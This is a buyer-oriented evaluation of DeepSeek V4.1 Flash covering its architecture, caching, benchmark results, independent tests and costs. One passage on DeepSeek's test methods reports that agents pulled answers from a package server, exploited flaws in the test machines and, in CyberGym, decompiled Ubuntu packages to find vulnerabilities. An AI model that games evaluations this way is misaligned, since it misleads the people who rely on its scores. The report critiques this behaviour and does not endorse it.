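# Evaluating DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for enterprise deployment: performance, compatibility and total cost

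## The model and the advice to test it before adopting it

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large language model from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China. It takes text and images as input and writes text. DeepSeek released it on 10 September 2026 at a low price and put the model files online for anyone to download. It published an updated version on 17 October. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) called it the smallest model in a new architecture family and claimed better benchmark results than V4 Pro, its larger and more expensive model from the previous generation.

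Although it is called the "smallest", the model has 552 billion parameters in its backbone, or main body. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine what the model writes. For any one piece of text, the model uses only 8 billion of them while reading and 16 billion while writing. It accepts up to a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 English words, and can write up to 384,000 tokens in reply.

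### Terms

Models read and write text in units called tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and vendors bill by the token. Most companies use a model through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes text from their own software and returns an answer. DeepSeek runs one for V4.1 Flash. A company can also run V4.1 Flash itself because the model has open weights, meaning that DeepSeek publishes the files that hold its parameters. They are under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

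DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them to process each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 384 small sub-networks, called experts. A router selects six of them for each token, and one further expert always runs. The parameters used for a token are called its active parameters, and they largely determine how much computation it requires. Memory requirements depend on the total number of parameters, because a server has to keep all the experts loaded.

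As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache (for "keys and values"), so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each word it writes. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up fast, expensive memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. A service can keep the cache after a request ends. If the next request begins with the same text, the service loads the stored cache and bills those tokens as cached input, for which DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of its normal input price.

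An agent harness is software that gives a model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop, so that it can, for example, open files, run tests and try again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. Reasoning effort is a setting from 1 to 100 that controls how much DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasons before it answers, and therefore how many tokens it writes.

### Why long inputs are cheap

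Agents read far more than they write, and most of what they read is repeated. Take an agent that starts with 50,000 tokens of code and instructions and works through 20 steps, each of which adds 5,000 tokens of file contents. The harness sends the whole history again at every step. Over the run, the model receives 1.95 million input tokens, of which 145,000 are new and the other 93% are repeats. The two costs that matter most are then reading new text and storing and reloading the results for old text. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes how the company worked to reduce both.

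They began with the cost of reading. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and in a conventional design every layer processes the whole prompt. V4.1 Flash has 40 layers in two halves, a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. The encoder reads the prompt. The decoder also needs keys and values for the prompt, so that it can look back at it while writing, but it does not work through the text to get them. Its first layer multiplies the encoder's final output by a learned matrix,

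C = H · W,

where H is that output, W the matrix and C the entries that go into the cache. The remaining decoder layers reuse the result.

The one exception is that every layer also attends closely to the most recent 128 tokens, and for this the decoder needs its own results. DeepSeek therefore runs the decoder over only the last 128 tokens of the prompt. For a prompt of a million tokens, a conventional 40-layer model performs 40 million layer computations (one token through one layer). V4.1 Flash performs 20 million in the encoder and 2,560 in the decoder. It therefore has half as many active parameters when processing a prompt as when generating text.

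The second saving is a smaller cache. The first two layers attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. Only four of the other 38 layers, three in the encoder and one in the decoder, store keys and values for the full text, and the rest read from those four. The three encoder layers also merge every two tokens into one entry. DeepSeek stores the entries as four-bit numbers, half the width its previous generation used for most of this cache.

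The dimensions in the technical report are enough to work out the total. An entry holds 512 four-bit numbers (256 bytes) and 32 bytes of scaling factors. With it goes a search key, which the model uses to find relevant entries, of 128 four-bit numbers with their own scaling factors (68 bytes). That makes 356 bytes per entry. Each encoder layer that stores entries needs half of this per token and the decoder layer needs all of it:

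3 × 178 + 356 = 890 bytes per token.

A million tokens then take 0.89 GB, and the full limit of 1,048,576 tokens takes 0.93 GB. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on the open-source serving software vLLM, also puts a full prompt under 1 GB, plus a small fixed amount for the 128-token windows. V4 Flash, the direct predecessor, needed about four times as much.

The model also limits the computation needed to look back at a long text. For each token it writes, a layer consults only 512 stored entries besides the nearest 128 tokens. The first decoder layer scans the full text to find these entries and marks up to 16,384 candidates, and later decoder layers search only among those candidates. According to DeepSeek, computation per written token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million.

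Between requests, DeepSeek moves the cache to cheaper storage and keeps it there for at least 72 hours. This stored copy is about an eighth the size of V4 Flash's because it leaves out the results for the 128-token windows. When those results are missing, the service recomputes them approximately from the last 128 tokens. The output is not mathematically identical to that of a full reading and depends slightly on where the reused text ends. DeepSeek's engineers report hardly any loss of quality in their experiments. A buyer who tries the model only on short, fresh prompts will never trigger this recomputation, but an agent in daily use may trigger it often.

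The model is still large. Besides the backbone, it has 196 billion parameters of lookup tables for short word sequences, and its files total about 511 GB, so the cache for a million-token prompt is less than 0.2% of what a server must hold. Generating output runs all 40 layers, and DeepSeek charges four times as much for output as for uncached input. Aleinikov (2026) concludes in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Explained* that whether an agent is cheap still depends on how much it writes, how often it hits the cache and how many tasks it solves.

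### The launch version and Flash-1017

Two sets of weights are called V4.1 Flash. The launch version, released on 10 September 2026, is also labelled 0909, after the date of its files. The update, Flash-1017, followed on 17 October. In its release note, DeepSeek (2026) claimed stronger benchmark results, faster completion of tasks and shorter outputs. The company's model card was more modest. Riley (2026) reported in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* that the card described a "minor update" that "reduces task execution time and output length", with no figure for either reduction.

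Flash-1017 has the same architecture and price as the earlier version. According to vLLM, the two versions share their configuration, tokenizer and prompt format, and differ only in the weights. Flash-1017 took over the existing API name, deepseek-flash, so API customers moved to it without changing anything. A company that tested the API in September and went live in November therefore deployed a different model from the one it had tested. Anyone who downloads the weights can choose either version and stay with it.

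### The September advice

Much of the commentary at launch recommended a trial before adoption. The most specific version came from Doets (2026), in *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, on the site of the AI consultancy DataNorth. Doets told companies to test the model "on your own repository, with your own harness, before you move any traffic", and to measure the cost per completed task before the price per token. (Cost per finished task, as the term is used here, means all spending on a set of tasks divided by the number completed acceptably.)

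Doets had three grounds for this. In DeepSeek's own results, the score on one coding test varied by nearly nine points depending on the harness. DeepSeek's comparison table omitted GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had shipped a week earlier. DeepSeek had also published neither hardware requirements nor the usual template for building prompts, which anyone hosting the model would need. Doets, an online marketeer at a firm that sells AI advice, relied on DeepSeek's documents and gave no measurements from DataNorth. But the first ground is strong, since DeepSeek had little to gain from publishing that spread. Doets also judged the model weak on the newest and hardest tests. That criticism now carries less weight, because DeepSeek has since reported that Flash-1017 cut the gap to Claude Opus 5 by more than half on one of them.

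The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* said the open question was whether DeepSeek's benchmarks would hold up in independent testing. In VentureBeat, Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) warned that comparing uncached input prices can hide one of the fastest-growing parts of an agent's bill. To show that companies needed the warning, Franzen cited VentureBeat's own July 2026 survey of 170 enterprises with more than 100 employees, in which only 47% said they rigorously track what they spend on AI computing and what they get for it. VentureBeat has an interest in promoting its research, and 170 firms is a modest sample, though respondents seem more likely to overstate how well they track spending than to understate it.

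The price table in Franzen's article also includes rival models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, MiniMax-M3, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark. MiMo-V2.5 Flash and the "contributor" tier of Muse Spark had lower list prices than V4.1 Flash, even at DeepSeek's off-peak rates.

Vendors gave similar advice, though they had products to sell whether or not a company adopted the model. Beam AI, which makes agent software, called a striking result on a single design benchmark "a reason to pilot, not a verdict", because earlier DeepSeek and other open models had been strong on cost but uneven over long tasks. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out GPUs, wrote that the download size, three times that of V4 Flash, "changes the self-hosting math completely". Yotta Labs could gain customers if companies find the model too large for their own machines, but anyone can check the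 size.

Gartner, a research firm that advises corporate technology buyers, had already given broader advice on the preceding V4 generation. It recommended running a pilot on long agent tasks and assessing hardware options to understand cost, availability, performance and operational trade-offs "before scaling production workloads". It also advised companies to redesign their systems around the model's efficiency instead of just swapping one model for another. This advice applies to V4.1 Flash only by analogy, but the new model is larger to host and departs further from the usual design, so the case for testing it is, if anything, stronger.

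The harness results suggest that low-priced models are not interchangeable, since a model can become less useful when it runs in a different harness. This supports testing a model before adopting it. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026), published in August during an earlier round of price cuts, compared AI models to electricity and gasoline, which people choose by price, mostly without knowing who produced them. If that comparison held, a long trial would waste time and buyers could choose by price alone. The price war does limit how long a trial can usefully run, since rival models and their prices may change before it ends.

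DeepSeek itself added some urgency at launch by announcing that it would redirect V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash within four days, a plan it then reversed. With that deadline gone, a buyer has time to answer three questions:

1. How well does Flash-1017 do the company's own tasks, next to the other low-priced models on sale at the time?
2. Does it work with the harness, prompts and servers that the company already has, and what would staff have to change?
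3. What does a finished task cost, once the sum includes the tokens the model writes, the share of input that misses the cache, failed attempts, staff time and any hardware?

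## DeepSeek's own benchmark results

The fullest set of performance figures for V4.1 Flash is in DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. It lists the launch version's scores on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks scored by a fixed method) beside those of six other models. Two are DeepSeek's previous generation, V4 Pro and V4 Flash. The others are two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. DeepSeek published a shorter list of scores for Flash-1017, with no rival companies' models for comparison.

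### The launch scores

The claim that this cheap model can match the leading ones rests largely on two coding benchmarks. In one of them, DeepSWE v1.1, a model works unaided on an existing software project, and a program checks how the finished software behaves, regardless of how the code is written. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, counts 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects in five languages. The tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

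Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks using a command line. The conference paper *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, with 89 tasks inspired by real workflows, and reported that the best models scored below 65%. By September 2026, all four models from other developers in DeepSeek's table scored above 88 on version 2.1, a lightly repaired version of 2.0, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The Terminal-Bench team has since started a harder set, numbered 3.0 and then 4.0. For 4.0, the team dropped eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit, so scores on 3.0 and 4.0 are not directly comparable.

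The table shows results for the launch version and three of the six comparison models. Scores are percentages, except the Codeforces rating and NL2Repo-Bench score. A dash means DeepSeek gave no figure.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | V4.1 Flash (launch) | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long coding tasks in existing projects | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 62.7 |
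| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs on a command line | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 87.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harder command-line jobs | 30.0 | 43.3 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Revised version of 3.0 | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.4 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from scratch | 20.3 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 15.5 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole code repository from a description | 65.4 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 61.5 |
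| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 43.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks | 31.8 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 25.7 |
| CyberGym | Work on software vulnerabilities | 88.1 | – | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Long software security tasks | 62.8 | – | 74.3 | 56.4 |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 15.3 | 22.1 | 33.7 | 5.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 90.9 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
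| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 36.8 (39.1 text only) | 56.3 | 44.5 | 42.7 (text only) |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | The same, with tools allowed | 63.9 | 63.6 | – | 60.0 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | 3471 | – | – | 3348 |
| MathArena Apex | Competition mathematics | 65.6 | – | – | 65.3 |
| Chartography | Read professional charts | 78.9 | 84.0 | 79.9 | – |
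| BabyVision | Visual reasoning | 89.6 | 94.1 | 88.9 | – |
| ZeroBench | Hard visual reasoning | 49.0 | 52.0 | 53.0 | – |

DeepSeek's own results don't support its claim that the model matches closed frontier models "on the vast majority of benchmarks". Opus 5 has scores on 15 of the 19 tests and beats the launch version on ten of them. GPT-5.6 Sol beats the launch version on nine of 16. The launch version does much better against open models. It beats Kimi K3 on 13 of 16 shared tests and ties with it on one, and it beats GLM-5.3 on 11 of 13.

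V4.1 Flash trails Opus 5 most on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (20.6 points), Humanity's Last Exam (19.5) and ProgramBench (16.7). DeepSeek attributes the weakness on Terminal-Bench 4.0 to tasks that need expert knowledge of a scientific field. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit that explanation, since the launch version gains 27 points with tools and draws level with Opus 5, which gains only seven. The model seems to know less than Opus 5 but to reason well enough about expert questions when it can look things up.

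In September, Doets warned against using the model for a research assistant because of its score on Humanity's Last Exam. The warning is sound for an assistant that answers from memory, but one that searches documents before answering is closer to the test with tools, where there was no gap.

### How DeepSeek ran the tests

DeepSeek measured every launch score at the maximum reasoning effort, 100. It ran most of the coding tests with a context of one million tokens in the Minimal mode of its own harness, which gives the model a single command-line tool. Some benchmarks called for other harnesses, so DeepSeek ran DeepSWE in mini-SWE, the simple harness that the public leaderboard also uses, and ran SEC-Bench Pro and the image tests in Claude Code. The image tests used a context of 512,000 tokens. For AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, DeepSeek used the official harnesses.

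These conditions are favourable, so a company that chooses a lower effort setting to save tokens, or runs the model in Codex, should expect lower scores.

DeepSeek also tried to prevent agents from cheating by finding answers on the test machine instead of working them out. The engineers restricted internet access and deleted each project's Git history, because the record of past changes can contain the solution. They also deleted leftover build files and downloaded packages. During training, they had seen agents pull answers from a package server and exploit flaws in the test machines.

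The precautions didn't fully work. In CyberGym, DeepSeek still saw the model decompile core Ubuntu packages to find vulnerabilities. DeepSeek doesn't state in its technical report how many times the model tried this or how many of those attempts earned a pass. The launch version's CyberGym lead over every rival with a score therefore deserves less weight than its size suggests.

Users can check one of DeepSeek's headline results themselves. According to the model card, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces, the download includes step-by-step instructions for repeating the DeepSWE test in both mini-SWE and DeepSeek's own harness. The card gives the launch version's NL2Repo-Bench score as 64.0, which differs slightly from the 65.4 in the technical report.

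### Where the rivals' scores came from

DeepSeek names a harness for each of its own results but gives no source for the other companies' figures, as Doets noticed. Some appear to be copied from public pages. GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.4 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 matches the score with OpenAI's Codex that Terminal-Bench published when it launched that version. Opus 5's 63.6 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools also appears in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a rival model.

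Other scores DeepSeek reports for competing models do not match any obvious source. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSeek reports 51.8 for Opus 5, 39.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37.9 for GLM-5.3. The leaderboard in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, lists them at 53.9, 37.3 and 41.8 respectively.

The errors don't all favour DeepSeek, since its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is higher than the leaderboard's. DeepSeek also gives GPT-5.6 Sol a higher score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, at 88.8, than the 85.77 reported by Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which used a different harness. Nothing here suggests that DeepSeek deliberately understated its rivals' scores, but a reader can't tell which rivals were tested under conditions like DeepSeek's.

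AutomationBench scores for the same model differ widely between reports. In August, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gave V4 Pro a score of 31.8 on the benchmark's public tasks. A month later the technical report gave it 43.2, although the log lists no new version of V4 Pro in between. V4 Flash's score rose from 25.1 to 37.7 between the same two documents. DeepSeek specifies version 1.0.6 of the benchmark in the later report, so the test or the set-up had probably changed. OpenAI reports much lower scores than DeepSeek does for Opus 5 (26.9 against 50.3) and GPT-5.6 Sol (18.1 against 45.8). The launch version's lead of 4.5 points over Opus 5 is therefore good evidence only if DeepSeek tested both models in the same way on the same version of the benchmark.

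For the same reason, filling the gaps in DeepSeek's table with scores from other sources would be misleading. OpenAI reports a score of 41.4 on AutomationBench for GPT-6 Astra, while DeepSeek reports 54.8 for V4.1 Flash. Comparing these scores would make V4.1 Flash look far better at office work than OpenAI's flagship, but the two companies evidently ran different tests.

### The missing models

DeepSeek's table omits GPT-6 Astra, possibly because DeepSeek did not have time to add it. The omission still makes the launch version look stronger on hard tasks, since OpenAI reports 57.9 for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, nearly twice DeepSeek's 31.2.

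For a company shopping by price, the bigger problem is that DeepSeek doesn't compare its model with any of the rivals in Franzen's price table. The only other small, cheap model in DeepSeek's benchmark table is V4 Flash, which the company was retiring. The results tell a buyer that V4.1 Flash can sometimes keep up with much more prominent models, but not whether it is the best choice at a similar price.

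The omission can hide close results. OpenAI's page lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models in Franzen's table, at 73.8 on DeepSWE, almost the same as V4.1 Flash and Opus 5.

### How much a small lead means

The launch version leads Opus 5 by 0.2 points on DeepSWE. The benchmark has 113 tasks, and DeepSeek ran each one eight times, so the lead amounts to about two of 904 attempts.

A rough calculation shows how far chance could move the score. The standard error of a pass rate p over n independent attempts is

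√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.742 and n = 904, the standard error is 1.5 points. But eight attempts at the same task are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If the outcome never varied between attempts, the repeats would add no information, so n would be 113 and the standard error 4.1 points. The actual standard error is between these two values, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 3 to 8 points. A copy of the benchmark's page, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), shows margins of 4 points for Claude Fable 5 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Comparing two models on identical tasks removes some of this noise, but not enough to make a 0.2-point lead meaningful.

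DeepSeek lists Opus 5 at 74.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0, while OpenAI lists them at 73.7 and 72.7. Rounding alone might explain the difference. The benchmark's page shows whole percentages, and DeepSeek appears to have copied the rounded numbers and added a decimal place.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI reports 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, while Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measured 68, a difference 30 times as large as DeepSeek's lead.

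V4.1 Flash leads Opus 5 by 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. DeepSeek ran each of the 89 tasks three times, so the lead amounts to four of 267 attempts. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists margins of error of two points or more for its top scores, so this result is also best treated as a tie.

A tie on DeepSWE doesn't show that two models are equally capable, either. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all score between 72.7 and 74.1 on DeepSWE, but their scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 range from 19.1 to 57.9. DeepSWE no longer separates the leading models, though it may still be a good guide to ordinary coding work, where a company might not need more than this level of ability.

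On Terminal-Bench 4.0, by contrast, the launch version trails by more than 20 points, which is far too much to be chance. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, but Snorkel AI puts the run-to-run margin for Opus 5 at 3.2 points.

### Whether it surpasses V4 Pro

At launch, DeepSeek described the new model's results as "ahead of flagship models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro", and used this to justify withdrawing V4 Pro. It also cited tests "by multiple parties" on performance, cost, speed and running time, but named none of the parties.

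V4 Pro has scores on 16 of the 19 tests, and the launch version beats it on 14. The launch version leads by wide margins on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (31.2 against 12.4) and DeepSWE (74.2 against 62.7), but the two models are nearly tied on MathArena Apex (65.6 against 65.3). V4 Pro leads by 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond and by 3.6 on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The claim therefore holds for agent work but not for expert questions answered from memory.

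DeepSeek's tests of the base models suggest why. A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, before the company teaches it to follow instructions and work as an agent. In the model card's table, V4 Pro's base model leads on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks. Its advantage is largest on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, where it scores 55.2 against 42.3. V4.1 Flash's base model leads on both coding tests.

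V4 Pro has about three times as many parameters as V4.1 Flash, and more parameters generally let a model store more facts. The second stage of training, which DeepSeek filled with synthetic agent tasks, appears to have made V4.1 Flash better than V4 Pro at practical work. A company that uses V4 Pro for coding agents has good reason to expect an improvement from switching to V4.1 Flash. A company that uses it to answer factual questions without a search tool should compare the two models before switching.

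### The October scores

DeepSeek published new results on ten of the 19 launch tests when it released Flash-1017. The last column repeats the September figures for Opus 5.

| Benchmark | Launch version | Flash-1017 | Gain | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 11.1 | 51.8 |
| ProgramBench | 20.3 | 29.1 | 8.8 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.8 | 42.6 | 5.8 | 56.3 |
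| AutomationBench | 54.8 | 60.5 | 5.7 | 50.3 |
| Chartography | 78.9 | 83.0 | 4.1 | 84.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 31.8 | 35.4 | 3.6 | 28.6 |
| BabyVision | 89.6 | 92.5 | 2.9 | 94.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 2.8 | 74.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 65.4 | 68.2 | 2.8 | 75.3 |
| ZeroBench | 49.0 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 52.0 |

All ten scores rose. Several of the gains are small enough that each could be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to have raised every score. Opus 5 still leads on the same seven tests, but by smaller margins. Flash-1017 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol's September scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ProgramBench and Chartography. On the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, it scores 44.0 and passes V4 Pro.

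The largest gain, 11.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, combines the effects of new weights and a different harness. DeepSeek ran Flash-1017 in Claude Code, whereas the launch score came from DeepSeek's own harness. DeepSeek published no run that would separate the two effects.

Some evidence suggests that most of the improvement came from the weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the launch version scored slightly lower in Claude Code than in DeepSeek's harness, so the switch to Claude Code might even have hidden part of the improvement. However, this inference rests on an easier test. The switch does improve the comparison with Anthropic's models, since the public leaderboard also runs them in Claude Code.

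Competing models had also improved. When V4.1 Flash came out, the best model then available on Snorkel AI's leaderboard was GPT-6 Astra, which scored 58.2 and led V4.1 Flash by 27 points. By 17 October Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which scores 64.8 and leads Flash-1017 by 22.5 points. The gap to Opus 5 halved, but the gap to the best available model shrank by about a sixth. Flash-1017 again compares better on DeepSWE. LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores, lists 79.0 as the highest in *DeepSWE 1.1*, two points above Flash-1017.

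DeepSeek has not published October scores for nine launch tests, including GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and all three security benchmarks. Its only figures for these tests are from launch and are for a model that its API no longer serves.

### The 95% claim and the limits DeepSeek admits

DeepSeek writes in the introduction to its technical report that the model "is capable of completing over 95% of real-world tasks". It doesn't define a real-world task, describe a sample or cite a study. No agent score in the launch table reaches 95. The model scores 54.8 on AutomationBench and 31.8 on Agents' Last Exam, the two tests closest to ordinary professional work.

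DeepSeek offers no evidence for the claim, so a buyer who budgeted for a 95% success rate would be guessing. The claim might still be true for some companies. Benchmark makers deliberately pick hard tasks, so a model could fail most of Agents' Last Exam and still complete nearly all the tasks an office gives it in a week.

DeepSeek makes more cautious claims in the report's closing pages. It says that using the model day to day is close to using Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, though it gives no scores for either, and that a gap remains on the most challenging tasks. It adds that similar benchmark scores don't make the model equal to the leading closed systems on difficult reasoning and edge cases. It also acknowledges that the model is clearly behind the largest closed models overall in work with images.

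DeepSeek's most specific warning concerns two of the shortcuts the model uses to process long inputs efficiently. The model may select the wrong stored entries when it looks back over a text and miss the relevant passage. The approximate recomputation after a cache hit may also introduce errors. DeepSeek says either shortcut may degrade results in cases it hasn't tested. Its internal tests found no systematic degradation, and it plans further stress tests of both.

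The published scores don't help much in judging that risk. The coding tests allowed up to a million tokens of context, but DeepSeek doesn't report how much of it the tasks used. Neither the launch table nor the October list includes a test devoted to long documents. The one relevant result is for the base model, which scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long texts. V4 Flash's base model scored 44.7 and V4 Pro's scored 51.5. A company that wants to use the model on long contracts or case files would have no long-document score from DeepSeek for either version that customers can use.

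## Independent tests against other low-cost models

Artificial Analysis ran its own tests on both versions of V4.1 Flash and on several low-cost models that DeepSeek left out of its table. In September, the launch version scored 40 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall measure. V4 Flash scored 35, and GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight rival in the same class, scored 42.

Yotta Labs reported all three scores. The first also appears in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* and the second in its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reproduces a launch-day post in which Artificial Analysis placed the new model above V4 Pro. That ranking gives some outside support to DeepSeek's claim to have overtaken its own flagship.

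### How the index works

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Version 4.3, which was current when V4.1 Flash came out, combined ten tests. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, combines nine and gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each.

The tests are closer to office work than most in DeepSeek's table. In AA-Briefcase, the model gets the files of a simulated business project (spreadsheets, emails, interview transcripts, PDFs) and has up to 500 turns, with no internet access, to produce the required documents. AutomationBench-AA has 657 workflows in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A model earns credit for the share of objectives it completes, but gets nothing for a task if it breaks a guardrail. FrontierCode 2.0 consists of 132 changes to real open-source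 projects, and a change scores zero if it fails any blocking check.

Artificial Analysis runs every model under the same conditions, which removes the main doubt about DeepSeek's table, where the source of the rivals' figures was unclear. Private questions or answers also make up 60% of version 5, and developers can't easily train on these. One weakness is that the AA-Briefcase judges are all language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three to limit bias towards a judge's own model family, but no panel includes a DeepSeek model.

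A score means little without its version number, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests that have become too easy. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond and added AA-Briefcase. Three days later, it replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. V4 Flash scored 50 when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in July, but 35 on version 4.3.

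Flash-1017's score also dropped, from 45 on version 4.3.2 to 32 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. DeepSeek's models have improved since July, but comparing V4 Flash's 50 with Flash-1017's 32 would wrongly suggest that they had got much worse.

Most of the 13-point drop seems to come from the choice of tests. Version 5 omits three on which the launch version had done well: reasoning over long texts (84%), scientific programming (52%) and a set of professional tasks called GDPval-AA, where its rating converts to 55 out of 100. In their place are two hard ones. Flash-1017 scores 28% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research jobs on a command line. Together they carry 30% of the weight and supply only 6 of the model's 32 points:

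0.15 × 28 + 0.15 × 13 = 6.15.

### The launch version, test by test

In the autumn, Artificial Analysis revised the ratings for two of the version 4.3 tests, which lowered the launch version's score from 40 to 39. The table compares its scores after that revision with those of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's larger model, using figures from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とGLM-5.3 (Max)*. Figures are percentages unless marked otherwise. The ratings work like chess ratings and rise when graders prefer a model's work to another model's.

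| Test | What the model has to do | V4.1 Flash (launch) | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (rating) | Business projects with many source files | 1426 | 1511 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 (rating) | Professional tasks that end in a finished file | 1600 | 1644 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows | 69 | 62 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Hard command-line jobs | 27 | 42 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 52 | 59 |
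| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 39 | 42 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 13 | 11 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 14 | 19 |
| AA-Omniscience (−100 to 100) | Factual questions | −5 | 14 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reasoning over long texts | 84 | 80 |
| Intelligence Index | All ten tests | 39 | 45 |

(The 1600 is a fixed point. Artificial Analysis set the GDPval-AA scale by assigning V4.1 Flash that rating.)

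The GDP.pdf and AA-LCR scores help fill the gap DeepSeek left on long documents. On AA-LCR, the launch version beats GLM-5.3 by four points and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 by five. This result gives no sign that DeepSeek's shortcuts for reading long inputs reduce the model's accuracy, at least at the lengths this test uses.

The 13% on GDP.pdf looks alarming next to that 84%, but the scoring is much stricter. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and an answer passes only if it meets every one. If a model met each criterion 85% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass

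0.85^12.75 ≈ 0.13

of the tasks. Real failures cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many of the failed answers were mostly right. A company that needs complete answers from long contracts would still have to check nearly all of them. Grok 4.5 reached 19%, and the best model on the test in October reached 33%.

### Where the results match DeepSeek's

Three of these tests also appear in DeepSeek's launch table, so it is possible to compare the two sets of scores directly.

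| Test | Who ran or reported it | V4.1 Flash (launch) | V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | DeepSeek | 54.8 | 37.7 | 48.8 |
| AutomationBench | Artificial Analysis | 69 | 54 | 62 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSeek | 31.2 | 7.0 | 37.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 27 | 12 | 42 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek | 36.8 | 37.8 | 42.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Artificial Analysis | 39 | 39 | 42 |

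Artificial Analysis, which uses private tasks and gives partial credit, reports AutomationBench scores about 15 points higher than DeepSeek's, but the gaps between models are similar. DeepSeek puts the launch version 6 points ahead of GLM-5.3 and 17 ahead of V4 Flash, while Artificial Analysis puts it 7 and 15 ahead. This is good evidence that the model is strong in office workflows, even if the right absolute score is uncertain. It doesn't settle the comparison with Claude Opus 5, where DeepSeek's figure was most in doubt.

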